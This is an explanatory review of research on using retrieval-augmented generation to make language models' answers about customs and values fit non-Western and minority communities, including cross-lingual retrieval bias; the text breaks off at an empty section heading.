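# Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Cultural Relevance and Value Sensitivity in Non-Western and Marginalised Communities

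## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why use it for culture and values?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to prompts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on what it learned in training. Developers use RAG mostly to keep answers current and to reduce invented facts. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and financial summaries among its applications.

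Language models handle American etiquette better than Indian etiquette, and their answers to questions about religion, family or authority tend to resemble those of Western survey respondents. Some developers and researchers use retrieval-augmented generation to try to correct this by giving the model documents from the place or group concerned. Whether this works depends a good deal on who picks the documents and what counts as a good answer.

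### Why models lean towards the West

Language models learn about the world from their training text, and Western internet users wrote most of that text, largely in English. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested five GPT models on questions from international values surveys and found that their answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

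Models newer than those five still show the tilt. The best recent measurement comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They took a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. The models made societies look too alike: their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did. They were also poor at telling strict societies from lenient ones. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

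When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These default ratings were not especially close to the American respondents' survey answers, so they reflect the models' estimates of American views more than those views themselves. About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative, though they tracked representative surveys fairly well on three values questions.

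The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour than in ordinary behaviour. If so, RAG has the same problem, because it can't retrieve information that nobody has written down.

Several countries have responded by building their own models. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian-built models with six global ones and found the Indian models no closer to Indian values or customs. On a map of survey values, the average American was closer to India than any of the six Indian models were under ordinary prompting. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53% of Indian respondents called it somewhat or very good, but Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, put 98% of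 its probability on "very bad". Agarwal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training data. The makers of several Indian models had machine-translated English training examples into Hindi, and this small amount of data was added to a much larger body of Western text. The models were small and some are now old, so the exact scores will not apply to current ones.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found a pattern in China similar to India's. On average, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more than 40 points per dimension away from China's survey profile and less than 20 from the American one. One plausible explanation, from *Computational Orientalism* (2026), is that a model's country of origin shapes its outlook only if its training data excludes Western digital text, which is true of hardly any English-capable model.

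Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models and found that all ten they could place on the values map fell in its "self-expressive" half, where Western countries cluster. But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as the distance between some countries. The evidence that models lean Western is solid, but the measurements are not precise enough to support a claim that a particular model "thinks like Sweden."

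### How the pipeline works

A left-handed woman in Jaipur who is about to meet her fiancé's parents for dinner might ask a chatbot whether it is all right to eat with her left hand. Many Indians consider it disrespectful to eat or pass food with the left hand, but models do not reliably apply this rule. Agarwal and colleagues report a test question in which a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand. Sarvam-M judged this acceptable, although the global model it was built on gave the right answer.

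Most of the work in a RAG system happens before the user types anything. Someone first collects documents, perhaps advice columns from Hindi newspapers, interviews with older relatives and a few essays by left-handed people. This fixed collection is the knowledge base. Software splits each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, because a whole book would be too long to use well in a prompt. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the vectors.

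When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that picks documents, compares the question with the stored chunks, usually by cosine similarity:

$$
\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}
$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the chunk's. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the question's vector is (2, 1, 0) and that of a passage on dining with in-laws is (4, 2, 1), the similarity is 10 ÷ √105, or about 0.98. If a passage on the price of wedding halls has the vector (1, 0, 3), its similarity to the question is 2 ÷ √50, or about 0.28, so the retriever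 drops it and keeps the passage on in-laws.

The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A tourist's blog post on "why Indians never eat with the left hand" could easily score higher than a left-handed Indian woman's account of what her family does.

The retriever might return twenty chunks. Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each chunk, reorders the chunks and selects which ones go into the prompt. This is slower than comparing vectors but more accurate. In the example, it might drop a passage on left-handed cricketers and move up one about families who make allowances for left-handed relatives. Software pastes the remaining chunks into the prompt above the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The language model, called the generator, then writes the answer. A good answer might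 explain that many families expect people to eat and serve with the right hand, that some relax this for left-handed people, and that her fiancé could mention it to his parents beforehand.

If nobody put left-handed people's accounts into the knowledge base, no later step can supply them. Even a good passage in the prompt does not guarantee a good answer. In etiquette tests by Agarwal and colleagues, global models improved as the question spelled out more of the local rule, but two of the Indian models stayed near chance even when the question stated the full rule. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, which often identified a taboo correctly and then failed to act on it. A fair test of RAG therefore needs a no-retrieval baseline, in which the same model answers the same question without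 the documents.

Many chatbots now retrieve from the open web instead, which is called search grounding. The model decides whether to search, writes its own queries, reads some of the results and may search again. For the woman in Jaipur, this could bring up a discussion posted last week, which a fixed knowledge base would lack. But the search engine's ranking determines which pages the model is shown, the results can change from day to day, and no one has checked the pages for this purpose. The web also has the same imbalance as the training data. For a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training or retrieval, a search may turn up mainly what outsiders have written in English. A fixed knowledge base is narrower and goes stale unless someone maintains it, but its owner can read every document in it and remove any of them.

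### Prompting and further training as alternatives

The simplest alternative to RAG is to tell the model which culture to adopt, which researchers call cultural prompting. It works rather well for broad values. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate answers to ten values questions for 40 countries, then placed the answers on a map of cultural values. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. By comparison, the average country sits 0.40 units from the map's centre. But the answers were out of date. They best matched surveys taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt barely helped.

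Eriksson and colleagues also named the society in their main prompts but got much worse results, most likely because less has been written about their subject. Researchers have published national figures on religiosity and national pride for decades, whereas few people have written about where it is polite to read a newspaper.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) measured the gap between models' answers and those of survey respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's gap started at about 0.34. Stating that the user came from a given country barely changed it. Asking the model to answer as a person from that country reduced it to 0.31, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. A chatbot given only its user's location is in the first of these situations, where prompting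 had the least effect.

Cultural prompting also tends to make models answer as if a country had one typical citizen. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected values and judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Prompting brought the models' answers closer to each community's, but they were less diverse than the real answers and leaned towards particular subgroups.

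Further training is the more ambitious option, and its results are mixed. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined five models, each adapted to a single language. All five became more proficient in that language, but only the Greek and Polish models, not the Persian and Arabic ones, showed a gain in access to local cultural knowledge beyond what better language skills would explain. Training can also make a model worse. On Indian etiquette questions that named only the country, Sarvam-M scored 35%, against 61% for the global model it was built from. Each new culture also needs its own data and training run, which Luther and Brown consider unrealistic for developers with limited resources.

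RAG could avoid much of this. Adding a document takes little work and has an immediate effect, with no retraining. If an answer cites the retrieved passages, a reader can trace a claim to its source and dispute it. RAG also suits what *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls region-embedded knowledge, meaning matters with a definite answer that circulate mainly within one community. A model can typically learn these only from native-language or specialised regional sources, which a knowledge base can include.

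For culture, the most important promise of retrieval-augmented generation is local control. Retraining a large model takes a company's resources, but a local university or charity can manage a folder of documents. Agarwal and colleagues propose that such organisations maintain small, regularly updated collections of local norms and examples, and decide what goes into them and who may use them. The proposal is for auditing models, but the same collections could serve as knowledge bases.

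Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether models lack information about particular societies or have it and fail to use it. Retrieved documents directly supply missing information, but they may help less when a model already has the information and still answers like an American.

### What a good answer gets right

An answer about a culture can be right in three separate ways. It can get the facts right: which hand people in Jaipur eat with, or which office issues a marriage certificate. It can represent the norms and values correctly, including how strongly people hold them and how much they disagree. And it can respect the person asking, who may not share the views of the majority. (Cultural fluency, writing about a place as someone who has lived there would, is different again.)

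Cultural relevance is how well an answer fits the facts, institutions, customs and language of the place or community it is for. Value sensitivity is how well an answer recognises and respects what matters to the person or group concerned, including where they disagree with those around them. Much of the research above tests how closely a model matches a national average, which is a poor measure of value sensitivity in this sense. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is always better.

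Tact can satisfy both the norm and the person in the case of the left-handed dinner guest, but in some cases nothing can. Suppose a gay man lives in a country where most survey respondents say that homosexuality is never justifiable, and he asks whether there is something wrong with him. An answer that faithfully reproduced his country's values would be yes.

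## Does retrieval improve answers about everyday life and customs?

Retrieval often raises scores on multiple-choice tests about everyday life and customs, by as much as 25 percentage points in one study, though in others it made no difference or made the answers worse. It has helped much less with open-ended writing. Questions such as which fruit people in a country eat most, or whether a dinner guest there should arrive exactly on time, are the easiest case for retrieval-augmented generation because a local could usually confirm the answer, nobody has to decide whose values it should follow, and one document containing the fact ought to be enough.

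### A knowledge base against a web search

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested retrieval from two sources, a knowledge base they built and Google search. The knowledge base combined about 468,000 short entries from four existing datasets. Roughly half came from CultureAtlas, a collection of summaries of Wikipedia articles about cultures and their norms. Another 199,000 came from Cube, a list of dishes, landmarks and art forms, which the team turned into bare sentences such as "Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria". CultureBank supplied 23,000 descriptions of customs taken from TikTok and Reddit. The remaining 6,871 came from SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes.

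The knowledge base was less useful than its size suggests. The team tested ten countries: the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Spain, Greece, Ethiopia, Iran, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Cube, which makes up more than 40% of the knowledge base, covers only one of them, the United States, and has almost no information about the other nine. About 19% of the CultureAtlas entries and 25% of the CultureBank entries are also about the United States.

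The retriever returned five entries for each question. In some runs all five went into the prompt, and in others the model first dropped any it judged irrelevant. The three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, were small models from 2024. Only Gemini could use the search service.

BLEnD, the first test, covers everyday facts about food, sport, family and education. The team used about 34,000 of its multiple-choice questions, all in English. One question is about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, and the options are "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. The correct answer is "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. Gemini picked Real Madrid without retrieval but answered correctly with search. Across all the Ethiopian questions, Gemini scored 60.3% without retrieval, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base setting and 74.2% with search.

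The model also chose the right team in some knowledge-base settings, although none of the retrieved entries mentioned the club. After the relevance check, the only entry left was about sport in Ethiopia in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that this entry may have steered the model away from foreign teams. It would not help the model choose between two Ethiopian clubs.

Across all ten countries, search significantly improved Gemini's score. GPT-4o mini did best with the unfiltered knowledge base, scoring slightly higher than Gemini with search. Retrieval did not improve OLMo's score. For the three models combined, the best knowledge-base setting reached 80.5%, not a significant improvement on the no-retrieval baseline (p = 0.09).

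The second test, NormAd, covers social norms. The model reads about 2,600 short stories and must classify a character's behaviour in each as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one story, Sarah arrives at a friend's gathering in Egypt and greets everyone individually before sitting down. One version of the test names only the country, and another also states a relevant value, such as respect and modesty. Search again worked best for Gemini in both versions. For GPT-4o mini, the filtered knowledge base worked best when the prompt named only the country, but no retrieval worked best when the prompt also stated the value. The value probably already gave the model most of the information it needed, and the extra entries were a distraction.

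For NormAd questions, retrieved entries often described the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, and this sometimes led the models to wrong answers. For the left-handed dinner guest in Jaipur, the retriever might return one passage on Indian weddings and another on left-handed people in Britain. Checking entries for relevance helped somewhat. Over the three models combined, the filtered knowledge base did significantly better than no retrieval on both versions of NormAd, but not on BLEnD.

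NormAd gives each story a single correct label, so it cannot show whether a model knows that customs differ between families in the same country. The comparison between the knowledge base and the web is better evidence about this knowledge base than about knowledge bases in general, because the team built it from existing datasets. A collection that Ethiopians had written to answer questions about Ethiopia might have done much better.

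### Search and stereotypes

The third test, also from SeeGULL, uses about 4,600 questions to measure whether a model avoids stereotypes. A typical question describes a person as "a fighter" and asks whether this person is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. One of the four nationalities matches a known stereotype. The only correct answer is a question mark, meaning that the model is unsure.

Gemini without retrieval did better than any other combination of model and method. With search, it chose the stereotyped nationality far more often. The *t* statistic, which compares a difference with the noise in the data, was 63 for this decline in performance and 6.5 for the improvement from search on BLEnD, even though BLEnD had seven times as many questions.

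Web search is a bad way to answer a question about which nationality has a particular character trait. Nobody can tell, but few web pages say so, while many link nationalities with traits. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that text from the web can lead a model to treat a stereotype as a fact. When a model gives more stereotyped answers with retrieval than without it, researchers call this bias amplification, and it can happen with curated documents too.

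In this test, however, Gemini did relatively well with the knowledge base, even though it contained thousands of stereotypes. This may be because every SeeGULL entry labelled its claim as a stereotype, in the form "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional". Web pages that repeat stereotypes rarely do this. The team did not test this explanation, but it would be easy to do so by removing the labels and running the questions again.

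### Harder questions and newer models

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models without multiple-choice options or English wording, both of which make questions easier for them. It has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, including Thai, Malay, Korean and Russian. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as regional forums, folklore websites and Japan's National Diet Library. Each question has one short answer.

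Without retrieval, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 39.5% correctly, largely because it gave no definite answer to 38.8%. In nearly half of all wrong answers, the model named the wrong custom, belief or symbol, often a more famous one from the same region, much as in the Real Madrid mistake.

These low scores are partly by design. The team tried draft questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a ByteDance Doubao model, and sent a question back for review if a model usually answered it correctly. The final set therefore leans towards facts that these model families lack, which should leave retrieval plenty of room to help.

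Retrieval helped only a little when Chen and colleagues gave three models the results of a standard web-search pipeline. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%.

These gains are hard to interpret because the scores in the retrieval experiment don't match the main results. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.0% in the main table, more than twice its score in the retrieval experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The retrieval prompt required answers without explanation, which could have lowered scores if the no-retrieval runs had the same restriction. The experiment may also have used a harder subset of questions. The comparison within the experiment may still be sound, but adding five points to GPT-5.2's 44.5% in the main table would not give a reliable estimate of its score with search.

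Chen and colleagues say search added little because search engines index local sources poorly and models fail to use the evidence they receive. Accuracy scores alone cannot show how much each problem contributes. The answers were on the web, since the question writers had to supply at least one source link for each. But the team found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a search that returned mostly English pages would have missed the evidence for nearly all of them.

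When models reported more than 90% confidence in an answer, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. If a chatbot decides for itself when to search, this overconfidence may keep it from searching on some of the questions that most need it, such as one about a mourning custom in Thailand.

The retrieval experiment used a single pipeline, and the team could not connect Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, to it. The test also leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish, along with most of the world's low-resource languages. The newest model tested with retrieval, GPT-5.2, is already dated. In the main table, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 points more than GPT-5.2, both without retrieval, which is about twice what search added to GPT-5.2. Models from late 2026 may search much better than GPT-5.2 did, or they may already know more of the answers, but neither this experiment nor the older ones can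 show which.

### In the collection, found and used

Retrieval can supply a fact only if the collection contains it, the retriever finds it, and the generator uses it. A final score doesn't show which of these steps failed, and each failure needs a different fix.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the culture of the Hakka, a Han Chinese people who have their own language and are a minority in Taiwan. The team compiled an encyclopedia of Hakka culture with 2,029 entries and added 1,693 more from a Ministry of Education collection. They generated 36,522 draft questions from these entries, so the fact needed to answer each question is almost certainly available to retrieve. Experts in Hakka language and culture reviewed and corrected the drafts, which left 10,158 multiple-choice questions.

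GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick scored 80% to 82% overall without retrieval and 90% to 93% with it. On questions that only required recalling a fact, Gemini rose from 76.6% to 96.7% and GPT-4.1 mini from 68.8% to 93.9%.

Those are very large gains, but the questions were written from the same material the models could retrieve. That is a fair test for a museum or an archive whose visitors ask about its collection, but it provides little evidence about a public chatbot, whose users ask about anything. The paper is also inconsistent about which models had retrieval. Its results table reports retrieval for all three models, while one part of the methods section lists GPT-4o, Claude, LLaMA 3 and Gemini and states that only LLaMA 3 had it. It is therefore unclear which set-up produced the figures.

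*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) adds pictures, which makes it easier to study how models find and use a fact. It draws more than 80,000 picture questions from two existing tests. CVQA covers ten areas of culture in 30 countries, and WorldCuisines covers food. In one example, models had to name a dish from a picture of a plate of yellow rice. They guessed biryani until the retriever supplied an entry on Indian lemon rice, which led them to the right answer, chitranna.

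The knowledge base consisted of Wikipedia articles, about 307,000 for CVQA and 223,000 for WorldCuisines. The team collected them by searching for the correct answers as well as the questions, so they probably cover the tested facts better than a real-world knowledge base would. The 11 open models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The scores below are for seven of these models with the better of two retrievers that search using both the picture and the question.

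| Model and size in billions of parameters | CVQA, no retrieval | CVQA, with retrieval | WorldCuisines, no retrieval | WorldCuisines, with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 4 | 59.2% | 65.0% | 48.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 74.3% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 | 56.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 | 58.5% | 62.0% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
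| Qwen3-VL, 8 | 64.1% | 66.2% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 | 72.3% | 74.4% | 65.5% | 65.7% |

Anugraha and colleagues conclude that retrieval consistently helps small models and often hurts large ones. The Gemma and Qwen2.5 results fit that conclusion, but the Qwen3 results do not fit it well. With retrieval, the two smaller Qwen3 models lost accuracy on food questions, and the largest gained accuracy on CVQA.

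The choice of retriever could matter more than the size of the model. In tests using the same small Gemma model and the same collection, the model gained 5.7 points on CVQA with the better retriever and lost 2.5 with the other picture-and-question retriever. It lost 6.1 when the system first turned the picture into a caption and then searched with the caption and the question.

Two rates explain how the same kind of help can raise one score and lower another. Retention, *r*, is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct once the model has the documents. Correction, *c*, is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. If *a* is the model's accuracy without retrieval, its accuracy with retrieval is

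$$
a_{\text{retrieval}} = a\,r + (1-a)\,c
$$

Retrieval therefore helps only when

$$
(1-a)\,c > a\,(1-r)
$$

Suppose that, when given retrieved documents, a model keeps 90% of its correct answers and corrects 25% of its wrong ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 64%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 77% because it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Retrieval that helped a weak older model may therefore make a strong new one less accurate.

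The real rates depended heavily on how relevant the retrieved documents were. On CVQA, models kept only 40% to 60% of their correct answers when a model acting as judge rated the documents as irrelevant. With highly relevant documents, they kept 95% to 100% of their correct answers and corrected 80% to 90% of their mistakes. Large models were harder to mislead with bad documents but also less likely to change a wrong answer when they had good ones.

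Ordinary retrieval did not improve the large Gemma model's score on CVQA, evidently because the search missed useful articles in the collection. The model scored 74.3% without retrieval and 72.6% with it. When the team searched instead with a description written from the correct answer, the score rose to 86.9%. Putting that description directly into the prompt raised the score to 98.6%, but this result says little about the model's ability because the description was based on the answer.

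For food questions, by contrast, a better search query did not help the large Gemma model on WorldCuisines. Even with a human-written description of the dish in the prompt, its score rose only to 78.4%. Some WorldCuisines questions contain deliberately misleading hints, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

Researchers have tried to help models ignore documents that do not fit. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) uses a retrieval prompt that includes three statements about cultural norms, a warning that they "may describe a different country, group, or situation", and an instruction to keep any limits on whom a statement applies to. The warning addresses the partly matching entries that caused problems on NormAd.

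Another approach changes how the collection stores facts. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) compares ordinary retrieval with knowledge graphs on questions about Latin America. Knowledge graphs record facts as links between named things. They give developers tighter control over what enters the prompt, but the team built its graphs from Wikipedia articles, so the graphs have the same gaps as Wikipedia.

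### Knowing about a culture and writing from within it

Explaining a proverb takes more than factual knowledge. A word-for-word English translation of one Yoruba proverb that mentions pepper, salt and water makes little sense. In *Culturally-Grounded Chain-of-Thought (CG-CoT)*, Thakur (2025) tested whether retrieval helps a model explain 400 Yoruba proverbs. The retriever searched a curated collection for proverbs with similar meanings and added them to the prompt. With added reasoning steps, this method produced the following explanation of the pepper proverb: "Our actions, whether harsh or gentle, will inevitably affect others."

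Accuracy was 0.56 with no examples, 0.59 with ordinary examples and 0.66 with retrieved ones. The rise from 0.59 to 0.66 is the fairest estimate of retrieval's effect, since both of those prompts contained sample proverbs. Also asking the model to reason through the imagery barely changed accuracy (0.65) but raised its cultural depth score from 3.53 to 3.77 out of 5.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 rated these answers, and no Yoruba speaker did. If language models know too little about Yoruba culture to explain a proverb, it is doubtful that they can judge the cultural depth of an explanation. Thakur acknowledges this weakness and plans to involve native speakers. The paper also does not name the model that wrote the answers. The gain is plausible, but the study should be repeated with Yoruba speakers as judges.

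The Hakka study has a category called "creation", where all three models scored 83% to 85% without documents and retrieval added only 1 to 3 points. These questions were multiple-choice too, so the models only had to pick the idea that experts had marked as best. The results therefore don't show whether retrieval helps models create something, and a model that picks well may still write dull text.

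Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested retrieval on story writing. They turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd questions into requests for stories, such as one about a guest arriving at a dinner party at an acceptable time, with a version of each request for all ten countries. Gemini wrote each story without retrieval, with the filtered knowledge base and with search. Nine raters from each country scored how culturally informed the stories were on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced which story.

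The 90 raters gave about 2,700 scores, and the method made no significant difference to them (F = 0.18, p = 0.827). F compares the differences between methods with the random variation in the scores, and chance alone typically produces a value near 1. No method did significantly better in some countries than in others (F = 0.84, p = 0.651). The team calculated that the study had at least a 99.8% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, which statisticians usually place between small and medium. The study therefore probably would have detected a benefit that readers would easily notice, though it could have missed a very small one.

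Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise information about the subject when the prompt had asked for a story, and raters gave those answers low scores. The ratings for search therefore reflect both cultural quality and whether the model wrote a story at all, so a search system that reliably wrote stories might have scored higher. The team reports no such problem for the knowledge base, whose stories did no better than the others.

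The two published stories about a family meal in Mexico suggest why. The version without retrieval has mole poblano and tequila. The knowledge-base version has carne asada, tomatillo salsa and a guessing game called "quién es quién", and the team considers it much more specific. But retrieval changed the food more than the rest of the story, since both versions have a Don Miguel, a Doña Elena, a girl called Sofia and a man with a booming laugh.

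Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain the gap between the test scores and the ratings by distinguishing two kinds of cultural awareness. One is knowledge of facts about a culture, which multiple-choice questions measure and retrieval can improve. The other is cultural fluency, or writing as an insider would, which they found neither source improved much. They leave open how to improve fluency.

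The distinction makes sense, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The two tests differ in more than the kind of awareness they measure. Answering a multiple-choice question requires one particular fact, while a model writing a story can avoid whatever it doesn't know, so retrieval has less to fix. The stories also came from a single small model and were all in English, so Iranian and Korean raters were judging scenes such as family dinners in a language that the characters would probably not speak at home.

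The choice of documents may also matter. Encyclopedias and travel pages explain a culture to strangers, so they name dishes and spell out rules that a local would leave unsaid. A model that writes from such pages could easily sound like a guidebook. Short stories, letters or radio transcripts from the country might work better, though the team's knowledge base contained none.

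## Does the language of the retrieved documents change the answer?

Letters, radio transcripts and advice columns from a country are mostly in that country's languages, and retrieval systems often handle a document worse when it is in a different language from the question.

Suppose someone in Seoul asks a chatbot, in Korean, how many times to bow to the ancestors at *jesa*, a family memorial rite. The answer is twice, but English can interfere at four points. The collection may cover the rite only in English. The retriever may rank vague English pages above a good Korean one. The reranker may drop the Korean page. Even if that page reaches the prompt, the generator may rely on an English page next to it. Researchers have tested all four points and found a strong preference for documents in the question's own language, and a more disputed preference for English itself.

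### What the collection holds

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked which language editions of Wikipedia held the evidence for about 2,700 questions from MKQA, a set of English search queries that professional translators put into other languages. English Wikipedia held the evidence in 73.3% of cases, Japanese Wikipedia in 1.4% and Korean Wikipedia in 0.8%.

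English speakers typed the original queries, so English Wikipedia answers them, as expected. The evidence labels also come from a dataset built on English Wikipedia, so a Korean article with the same fact may not have counted as evidence. Native speakers wrote the MSQA questions from local sources, and these questions rarely had direct evidence in English. The question about *jesa* is probably closer to the MSQA questions.

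Park and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini pick out questions tied to a particular place. For several languages, about 20% of these had evidence only in the local Wikipedia. The percentages seem to be based on very few questions, though (12.5% for Korean is one in eight, and 6.67% for Chinese is one in fifteen), so they are rough at best.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots drawing on the open web cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, although most of the regions tested were not English-speaking. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for rbc.ru, the most cited Russian-language outlet.

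*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of chatbots' citations on mental health, found that chatbots cited local sources much less often for questions in smaller languages. National web domains received 38.0% of citations for questions in Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. Including Twi pages on foreign or international sites raised the Twi share from 2.5% to 37.6%. A Twi speaker may find such a page easy to read, but it may recommend services in another country.

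### What the retriever finds

Wikipedia has far more English than Arabic, which makes it hard to tell whether a retriever favours English or just has more English to retrieve. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) removed this imbalance in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*. They used two United Arab Emirates government websites, one with 390 laws and one with travel advice, each publishing its content in both Arabic and English. They kept one randomly chosen language version of each document and generated about 3,600 questions, each in a randomly chosen language. They then checked whether two widely used embedding models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5, retrieved a passage containing the answer among the top 20 results.

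| Question | Document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, E5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

For Arabic questions, retrieval never succeeded more often with English documents than with Arabic ones. With E5, retrieval was worse when the question and document were in different languages, whichever language the question was in. With BGE-M3, almost all the decline occurred when the question was in English and the document was in Arabic, as when a foreign worker in Dubai asks about an employment law. For the laws, this mismatch also cut the share of correct final answers from 68% to 30%.

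When Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to the language of the right document, the retriever did about equally well for every pairing of question and document language, so it could match questions to passages across languages. The problem was ranking Arabic and English passages in the same list. Suppose the right Arabic passage has a similarity of 0.70 to an English question, and twenty loosely related English passages score 0.72 because they are in the same language as the question. The Arabic passage would come first in an Arabic-only search, but in the mixed search it comes twenty-first and falls below the cutoff.

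A simple fix, retrieving ten passages from each language instead of the top 20 overall, raised the overall hit rate by about 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and about 20 for E5. This has little downside with two languages and equal amounts of text. It is less clear what to do with thirteen languages, since a fixed quota would fill most of the prompt with passages from languages that have no documents on the subject.

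### What the reranker keeps

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studied reranking with MKQA questions in 13 languages. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages from the Wikipedias in all 13 languages, and a reranker chose five. With one common reranker, around 60% of the chosen passages were in English or the question's language, according to the paper's results section, but the figure in its introduction is more than 70%.

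That could be the right choice if the best evidence were in those languages. To find out, the team sorted the 50 passages by language, reranked each group separately and had the generator write one answer per language. They then scored each answer by how many three-character sequences of the correct answer appeared in it, and kept the best. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6, and the best answers drew on documents in many languages.

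This shows that useful passages were often in the pool but didn't reach the prompt. However, it exaggerates the effect of language bias, because the procedure gives the generator up to 13 attempts at a question and counts only the best. Some attempts would succeed by luck, or because the model could answer without the retrieved passages. Even English questions, which a bias towards English should affect least, gained 9 points.

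Wang and colleagues then retrained two rerankers on documents, in any language, that had led generators to correct answers. The rerankers then chose documents in a more varied mix of languages, but the final answers improved by only 1 to 2 points. Either the retraining left most of the bias in place, or much of the 15-point gap was not due to bias. In the Emirati test, the reranker was the most reliable of the three components. When the retriever had found a passage containing the answer, the reranker kept such a passage in its top five 87% to 97% of the time.

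There is also a good reason to prefer documents in the question's language. *MLAIRE* (2026) gave models passages with the same meaning in English and in the language of a non-English question. The models answered less accurately from the English passages and were less likely to reply in the user's language. A reranker that puts a Korean page above an equally informative English one therefore probably helps someone asking in Korean, but the same preference does harm when the Korean page is worse.

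### What the generator cites

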